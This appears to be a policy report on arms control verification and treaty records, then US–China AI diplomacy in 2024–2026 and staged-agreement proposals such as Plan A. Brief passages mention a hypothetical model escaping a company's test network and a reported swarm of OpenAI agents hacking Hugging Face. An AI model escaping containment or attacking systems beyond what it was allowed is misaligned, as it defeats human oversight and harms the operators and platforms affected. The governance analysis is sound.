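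Verification has made it hard to keep a large chemical arsenal, but inspectors have been less successful with small, undeclared amounts. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 and handed over its declared stock, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons. Six months later, attackers in England used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, on a former Russian spy. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain imposed sanctions in July 2026 on seven scientists and two laboratories over Novichok and a chemical believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none has ever done so.

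### Whether an unverified ban is worse than none

Legal obligation does little to deter a breach that nobody is likely to notice. If the cheater pays the legal cost L only when it is caught, the detection condition becomes

d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R + L).

With L at 0.3, the required chance of detection falls only from 32 to 28 per cent. But if the actual chance is 5 per cent, L would have to be 11.8, more than three times the cheater's total gain from an undetected breach.

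Critics argue that an unverified treaty is worse than useless because it restrains only the side that takes it seriously. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, contends that the United States often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped, and seldom acts on their breaches for fear of damaging negotiations. If so, the complying side gets S, whereas without a treaty it would at least have had R. An open society is more exposed to this danger, because its press, legislature and courts make a secret programme harder to hide. The Soviet biological weapons programme appears to be a clear example, since it grew while the United States had no such weapons.

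But the treaty did not disarm the United States. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted their military value and the country had nuclear weapons. There is also little reason to think the Soviet Union would have built less without the treaty. The ban did force it to work in secret, so it could not openly threaten anyone with the weapons. When Pasechnik defected, the American and British governments could demand that the programme end because it was illegal, and Yeltsin ordered it closed. The ban may also have discouraged other countries from starting programmes, although most probably had little interest in germ weapons anyway.

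The defenders have the better case on biological weapons, but mainly because the United States did not depend on Soviet compliance for its safety. It could still threaten nuclear retaliation and continue vaccine research, both of which the convention allowed. Relying on an unverified promise would be much more dangerous for a state that gave up its only means of responding to a breakout. Such a state would be safer with no treaty, unless it had strong independent reasons to think its rival did not want the weapon.

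## The record of arms control treaties: effects and collapse

Inspectors can verify that every party is complying with a treaty, but to judge whether the treaty changed what the parties did, researchers have to estimate what they would have done without it.

### Whether good compliance means shallow promises

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally try to keep their treaties. They admit that counting cases can't prove this. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they argue that governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and that officials tend to follow existing rules because reconsidering every decision takes time and effort. They usually attribute failures to comply to unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that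 large changes take. They therefore prefer clarification and help to punishment, which is expensive and rarely used. Their position became known as the managerial view.

Chayes and Chayes cite a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes take this as evidence that a treaty can survive a serious violation. But the United States had also tied progress on further arms agreements to the radar, a form of enforcement that could work only because the Soviet Union wanted those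 agreements.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answered the managerial view by arguing that governments choose treaties they expect to keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes even after losing three-quarters of its rehearsals. A school board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestra switched to easier music.

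Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need heavier punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. In their illustration, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and have a discount factor of 0.95. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of a permanent trade war can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

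Cold War arms control fits this argument fairly well. SALT II allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent between 1979 and 1985, close to what both sides had planned anyway. START cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent, but by then the Soviet system was collapsing, and the Soviet Union would probably have built fewer weapons even without a treaty. The ambitious Washington naval treaty of 1922 had the worst compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, although the limit was 33,000. Downs and colleagues argue that confusion or a lack of capacity cannot explain such violations.

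The example of oil tankers gives some support to both views. For more than 20 years, tankers widely ignored international limits on dumping oil at sea. A 1978 agreement instead required separate tanks for ballast water, which port officials could check. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied. Because the new rule was easier to check and also carried a harsher penalty, the case cannot show how much each change contributed.

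For an agreement in stages, the argument implies that enforcement may have to grow stronger as the limits deepen.

### Screening and constraining

The most careful debate about whether legal commitments change behaviour concerns monetary policy rather than arms control. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons studied up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for those that had not. After allowing for economic differences, she estimated that acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

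Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that much of the change came before countries signed Article VIII. The share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall about four years beforehand, dropping from 70 per cent to 31 per cent. The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only once they had removed most or all of their restrictions. Von Stein's statistical model allows for unmeasured influences on both signing and later conduct, such as a government's commitment to open markets. In this model, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries, admitting those that would have complied anyway.

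Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Unwilling governments stay out, and a willing government that later runs into trouble may try harder to keep its word because it has signed. Some governments may also have removed restrictions early because they planned to sign, so part of the change before signature could be an effect of the treaty. They compared 42 to 47 new signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and estimated a reduction of 24 points in the year after signing. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 43 points, and the method corrects only for differences that researchers can measure. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the data with a model that allows for unmeasured influences but makes weaker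 assumptions than von Stein's. They found both screening and constraint, with a constraining effect that was smaller than in Simmons's original study but lasted much longer.

Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement resembles a staged agreement in which the legal commitment comes last. The evidence suggests that the binding promise added something to a change already under way, although probably less than a simple comparison implies. But traders quickly notice currency restrictions, and a country gains little from imposing them in secret, so the result is a poor guide to agreements on weapons that can be hidden.

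Screening could still be valuable between rivals who doubt each other's intentions, but a treaty that does nothing else protects its members only while the conditions that led them to join persist. Von Stein found that the legal commitment itself appears to have little effect once those conditions change.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and other fields

Researchers face the same problem with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A country with no interest in nuclear weapons loses nothing by joining, while one that wants them may join under pressure and then be hindered by inspectors. Both appear in the data as members without a bomb. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that six of 13 earlier statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, and that the other seven found mixed results or no significant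 relationship.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in their 2016 article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*. They treated each country in each year as one observation and matched members with non-members that were similar in other respects, including their estimated likelihood of ratifying the treaty. Members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 per cent for non-members.

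CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far, but not proof. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so no model can fully account for them. Differences in these hidden ambitions would have to be very large to reverse the result, however. Nuclear weapons programmes are also rare and their starting dates uncertain, so reclassifying a few cases can change a study's findings.

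The estimate measures the combined effect of everything that comes with membership, including the legal promise, inspections, help with civilian nuclear technology and the threat of penalties. It can't show which of these matters, or whether a treaty built up in stages would work better. It also mostly concerns states that faced pressure from much stronger ones, which two equal rivals would not face.

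NPT membership may also restrain a government that regrets its predecessor's decision to join, because expelling inspectors would reveal its plans. This may help explain why only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out.

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who examined 224 studies of treaties' effects and statistically synthesised the 82 stronger ones. They found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Successful treaties seemed to work more through norms and socialisation than through slow legal processes. Enforcement was the only design feature that looked likely to improve treaties in other fields, including security. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to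 Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites the review as a reason to doubt treaties that lack enforcement.

Selection could affect this finding too, because states may accept strong enforcement mainly where they expect to comply. Members of trade and finance treaties also usually gain from compliance at once and can see most breaches, advantages that enforcement clauses can't supply. An average across such different fields is a reason for caution about security treaties, but it is weak evidence about any particular one.

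### The dismantling of US–Russian arms control

Kuhn (2022) observed that researchers know little about what makes arms control institutions resilient. The institutions that Washington and Moscow built collapsed over 24 years.

| Treaty | How it ended | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| ABM, 1972 | The United States withdrew in June 2002 | Missile threats from other countries |
| INF, 1987 | The United States withdrew in August 2019 | A banned Russian missile |
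| Open Skies, 1992 | The United States withdrew in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 | Russian limits on flights; for Russia, the American exit |
| New START, 2010 | Russia suspended it in February 2023; it expired in February 2026 | American support for Ukraine, for the suspension |

President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty to build defences against countries such as North Korea, and did not accuse Russia of breaking it. Russia was then too weak to do much in response. The day after the American exit, it said it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. The two countries still cooperated in other areas. A month before the exit, their presidents had signed a short treaty to cut each side's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012.

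The INF treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing one, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States had another reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and had built hundreds of missiles of the banned types.

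The Open Skies Treaty allowed 34 countries to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left after objecting to Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia later left too, but the other members stayed.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads from 2018. The treaty was shallow for Russia by Downs and colleagues' test, because Russia already had only 1,537 when the treaty took effect in 2011. The United States had 1,800 and had to make cuts. Russia declared 1,549 in September 2022, so the limit may by then have been keeping it from deploying more.

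Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally barred them in August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. It stopped sharing data but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data.

In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that Trump declined and promised "a new era of arms control" involving China, but did not specify the format. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

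The expiry left American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without a binding limit. That had happened before, from October 1977, when the first SALT agreement ended, to December 1994, when START entered into force. But the two governments were negotiating new limits for most of those years, and the ABM Treaty still restricted their missile defences.

### What notice periods and precise rules achieved

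The United States gave the six months' notice that each treaty required before withdrawing, and it did not reverse any withdrawal during that time. The treaties did delay some American missile tests, though only briefly. In October 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed missile-tracking tests that might have breached the ABM Treaty, although the administration was already planning to abandon it. In 2019, the United States waited until 16 days after leaving the INF Treaty to test a missile that the treaty had banned.

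Russia avoided a notice period by suspending New START rather than withdrawing from it. The treaty had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but no tribunal could rule on it.

American law did little to slow the withdrawals. Bush and Trump withdrew from treaties without asking the Senate for a vote. A court dismissed a suit by 32 members of Congress over the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In 2020, the Trump administration ignored a law requiring it to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty.

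A precise rule helped to prove a violation only when the other side could observe what the rule restricted. Satellite images could show where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced, but they could not show the range of a parked missile. The American case against the 9M729 missile relied on intelligence that Washington would not publish in full, and INF inspections had ended in 2001. The NATO allies jointly endorsed the accusation only in December 2018, more than four years after Washington first made it public.

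Breaches of the duty to allow inspections were much easier to prove. When Russia refused inspectors under New START, its violation was clear without anyone counting warheads. The refusal could therefore serve as an early warning, but recognizing the breach did not restore inspections. The United States withheld its own data in response, which mattered little to Russia compared with what it had at stake in Ukraine.

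### Restraint after the law

Some restraint continued after the legal obligation had ended or stopped operating normally. In January 2025, the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded New START's warhead limit during parts of 2024, but the department could not be sure without inspections. Neither Russia nor the United States had begun a rapid build-up. This suggests that both still preferred the limits to an unrestricted arms race, as they had under the unratified SALT II.

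Restraint on intermediate-range missiles was weaker. After the INF treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first. NATO governments dismissed the promise because they believed Russia had already deployed one, the 9M729. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024 and abandoned its promise in August 2025, citing American deployments.

Such promises become harder to rely on as each side's information about the other's forces gets older. Both countries keep spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles without satellites detecting it. A government that still trusts its rival's last declaration in 2026 may have to plan for a much larger rival force a few years later, even if the rival has added nothing.

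### Design faults and changed circumstances

Better drafting probably would not have saved the ABM Treaty. It suited two rivals who both feared missile defences would speed up their arms race. By 2001, the United States was far stronger than Russia, worried about smaller countries' missiles, and believed it could build a limited defence against them. Stricter exit rules might have delayed the US withdrawal, but they would not have removed the reasons for it.

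The INF treaty had a clearer design fault, since its ban was permanent but its inspections lasted only 13 years. Continuing the inspections might have made the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile easier to settle, although Russia might have kept the missile away from the sites listed for inspection. China would still have been free to build the missiles that the treaty banned for its two members.

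China's nuclear buildup also made a replacement for New START harder to negotiate. Independent estimates put its arsenal at about 600 warheads in 2025, roughly twice as many as five years earlier. American officials want limits that include China, but China has refused to discuss them while the United States and Russia have far larger arsenals. Equal limits would let China keep building, and a freeze at current levels would leave it permanently behind. The old treaties avoided this problem because they involved only two countries with roughly equal nuclear strength.

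New START's fixed term did more damage. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, so it would end in 2026 unless they agreed on something new. When that date came, Russia was at war with Ukraine and the United States was arming Ukraine. If the treaty had been permanent, one of the two governments would have had to announce a withdrawal to end it and take the blame. That might not have stopped Trump, who had already left two arms treaties, and Russia's suspension of New START would have given him an easy justification.

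## What governments have agreed on AI so far

China and the United States now build the world's most capable AI systems. Their leaders have reached several understandings about AI since 2024, but none is legally binding. The two countries have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting any weapon, and China stayed out of the US–Russian arms treaties. A larger group of governments has negotiated one binding treaty on AI, but it exempts national defence.

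### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as worded in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They signed nothing, and each government published the commitment in its own summary of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had announced a similar policy in 2022, so the US did not have to change its policy. The commitment covers only the final decision. Software could still interpret the warning data and recommend a strike, and an officer who approved its advice within two minutes would arguably satisfy the wording.

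The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, never scheduled a second round of talks. Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". He used the word loosely and did not mean a treaty. Fudan University points out that Bessent's aim moves the talks away from direct military competition. It also makes them easier, because neither government has to restrain itself to oppose criminals and terrorists.

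The trade negotiators took charge of the subject. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi began a state visit to Washington three days later, and at the end of it each government published its own text. The American text appeared in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

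| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

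Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses human abilities. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration now uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The White House announced that he and Xi had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept using "AI" in its own texts. The difference probably matters little while both sides know what the Americans mean, but in a dispute, a government that had failed to report an accident with an ordinary model could argue that the model was not superintelligent.

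Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first rule applies to every military decision, including a drone's choice of target, while the second applies only to major actions and might allow a general to order an attack and leave the rest to software.

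China's published account includes neither rule. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence". Xinhua records no joint commitment on military AI. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

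Trump and Xi could easily have put something in writing. On the same day in Shenzhen, they and President Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which does not mention AI. Adding the Lima sentence would have extended it to Russia with little apparent downside. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

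### The November talks and the incident channel

The September announcements referred to a "next" exchange because the two trade teams had already discussed AI that month in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those exchanges as candid and constructive. The next round had not yet taken place when EconoTimes published *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) on 17 November. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's comments mentions that it had taken place. Neither government appears to have publicly confirmed a second round by late November.

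The channel does not seem to be working yet either. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments have not published a definition of an incident. Without one, officials would have to decide during an emergency whether to call the other capital about, for example, a model that escaped from a company's test network without harming anyone.

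### Deepening or only accumulating

The three dimensions of legalization, with verification added, give the following scores.

| Step | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024: human control of nuclear use | Low: matching statements, no signed text | Moderate: one narrow rule, but no definition of control | None | None |
| Beijing, May 2026: agreement to talk | Low | Low: no date or agenda | None | Each side can see whether talks occur |
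| Washington, September 2026: AI dialogue | Low | Moderate: a month, but a very broad subject | None | Each side can see whether talks occur |
| Washington, September 2026: incident channel | Low | Low: no definition of an incident | None | Neither side can see what the other leaves unreported |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans in military decisions | Lowest: absent from China's account | Low: two versions of the rule | None | None |

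The scores do not rise over time. Shenzhen covers far more military activity than Lima did, but Lima produced a single sentence that both governments published. The September dialogue is more definite than the May promise, but it mostly restores what the two countries had in Geneva in 2024. Nothing in the series limits what either country may build or deploy. The Helsinki rules on military exercises were also non-binding, but they set exact thresholds from the start.

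The series is not gradualism either, because neither government has made a later step conditional on an earlier one. Trump and Xi reached the Shenzhen understanding before the incident channel was running and without public confirmation that the November dialogue had taken place. So far the two governments have added commitments without deepening them.

The leaders of China and the US have met three times in seven months, after a standstill of more than a year. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which could add some substance. If it names contacts and sets out agreed procedures, the memorandum would be more precise than anything the two countries have on AI, although it would not be specifically about AI.

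The US and China have continued to compete during the talks. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, which China denied. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no contradiction between competing and negotiating, because he believes American leadership makes China willing to talk. China also has a reason to avoid limits, since a freeze would preserve the American lead.

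### Agreements among many governments

On 19 November, Trump told other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). For now, the American position rules out a global treaty that includes the United States, but not further deals between Washington and Beijing.

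The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, give people ways to challenge harmful decisions, and consider whether to impose a moratorium or ban on some uses. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, but China has not signed.

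The convention exempts most of what would matter in an arms race. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, so a laboratory could train a far more powerful model without coming under the convention. For private companies, governments may apply the rules directly or meet the convention's aims by other means. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and had not done so by the end of 2025.

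In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies that cannot make rules: a scientific panel of 40 experts, which will publish yearly assessments of AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue will meet annually, and its first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel could still help later negotiators, as the Montreal Protocol's scientific reviews did, but those reviews informed a treaty whose limits could be tightened, and the AI panel is not attached to any such treaty.

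Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, longer than any other AI issue, under a 1980 convention on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In 2019, its members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The United States, China and Russia all accepted these two points, probably because they restate existing law. In 2023, the members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so one state can block a treaty that all the others want. The experts were asked only to draft elements, so states would still have to negotiate and ratify any binding limits after the conference.

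A treaty on autonomous weapons has wide support, but not from the states that matter most. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, and three, including Russia, voted against it. The United States voted against a similar resolution in 2025. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force.

| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Verification | The United States and China |
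|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Low | Low | None | None | Both accept |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, 2023 | Low | Low | None | None | Both signed |
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Low | Low | None | None | United States only |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | High, once in force | Low to moderate | Low: a conference of the parties | Parties report on themselves | United States signed |
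| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Low | Low | Low: scientific assessment only | None | United States opposed the panel's membership |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, 2026 | Low | Low | None | None | Neither signed |

The United States and China have endorsed only non-binding texts on AI, and not all of those. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, supported a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but the United States and China declined. Nine months later, according to Bessent, their leaders agreed on something similar in private. The two countries may prefer a bilateral understanding because other governments have no say in interpreting it. It is also easier to abandon, since other governments have no text to cite.

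### First steps or substitutes for limits

Several analysts consider the incident channel useful even between governments that distrust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires only shared vulnerabilities. He said that agreed contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts early in a crisis. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, goes further and calls such a channel self-enforcing because both countries are vulnerable.

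Governments probably have good reason to tell each other about some AI incidents but not others. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If a similar swarm had broken into a Chinese electricity company, Washington would have had a strong reason to tell Beijing it was an accident before China retaliated. A government has much less to gain from reporting a failure that stays inside one of its own laboratories. The report would be embarrassing and might reveal how advanced the model was. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the US-China talks for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gives Beijing a reason to disclose less, much as Iraq feared what inspectors would learn about its leader's security.

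Earlier US–China hotlines are a poor precedent. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. With AI, private companies will also often know about an incident first, and the plans announced so far give them no role. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before a crisis occurs. Regular contact might help, but the 1999 and 2023 failures had political as well as practical causes, and a new hotline would not remove the political ones.

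Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects the channel to have little effect on the competition itself. The more serious criticism is that such agreements reduce pressure for real limits. In the weeks before the September summit, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, warning of a race to superintelligence, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all called for stricter regulation. The two governments could then respond by pointing to a dialogue and a hotline. The 1963 partial test ban probably weakened the push for a complete ban in much the same way.

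But an agreement can displace a stronger one only if the stronger one was available. Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state media had called the warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Neither government was close to accepting limits in September, so the dialogue probably has done little harm so far. The danger would grow if public alarm made limits politically possible and leaders offered more talks instead.

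The optimistic reading is easy to test because neither government would give up much by defining an incident and naming the officials who would answer the line. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they still haven't settled these details after the summit, another joint statement in favour of human control shouldn't raise expectations much.

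## Proposals for staged agreements on advanced AI

Researchers outside government have proposed staged agreements that would limit the AI systems the United States and China build. Four of these proposals differ considerably in how their stages work.

The newest proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, released in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin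 and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which development would pause only if the risks were unacceptable. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have examined a looser option, a framework convention on AI.

| | Plan A | Superintelligence draft | Conditional treaty | Framework convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First promise | Declare AI chips, then pause new training | Transparency and confidence-building measures | Submit large models to audits | Shared aims and procedures |
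| Later promises | Resume training in the open under a shared ceiling; pause again at expert level | No large training runs, and no research towards superintelligence | Stop development that is too risky | Protocols with specific limits |
| What triggers the next step | Both governments accept that it is safe | Growing political will | The results of audits | Agreement on a protocol |
| Who checks | Each side's auditors, rival companies and the public | The two governments, with a technical body | A network of AI safety institutes | Whoever a protocol appoints |
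| Response to danger or breach | Bargaining, then destruction of new data centres | Dispute settlement, sanctions, then disruption of the project | The institutes can order a pause | Left to the protocols |

### Plan A

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a staged agreement in which the United States and China first declare where their AI chips are, then stop training new models while existing ones stay in use. Training resumes only after long negotiations and under "Total Research Transparency", in which companies publish their training methods but keep the weights (the numbers that determine how a finished model behaves) secret. From the early 2030s, both governments raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

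The strictest limit on training therefore comes near the beginning. Theory suggests that a state unsure of its rival should start with a smaller commitment, but a training pause is at least easy to reverse. The plan also delivers most of its rewards late. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that each year of shared growth would give the two countries more to lose if the agreement broke down.

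Plan A relies on gradual steps and verification much more than on law. Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the constant contact between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War. He doesn't expect the two governments in Plan A to sign a detailed treaty and then carry it out separately.

Plan A allows both countries to keep building data centres, so if a breach restarted the race after several years, it would be much faster. Kokotajlo suggests that a country one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that this matters little to someone who already thinks disaster is almost certain, but could make the deal look more dangerous than no deal to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent.

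Plan A proposes making the new compute easy to destroy. Chips could be built to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. Neither could defend these sites against its rival, so each would destroy its own chips before the other captured them. This is meant to return both sides to their earlier position without missile strikes on either homeland.

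A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of this destruction. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The essay adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. A government might also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, such as its own economy depending less on chips. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than an unregulated race, and that they would welcome a better procedure.

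The reply doesn't deal with small violations. If a government can punish a missed report only by wrecking both countries' data centres, its threat to do so is hard to believe, like that of Schelling's aid donor. Plan A would be more credible with smaller penalties, such as delaying the next rise in the ceiling or switching off a few of the offender's chips for a month.

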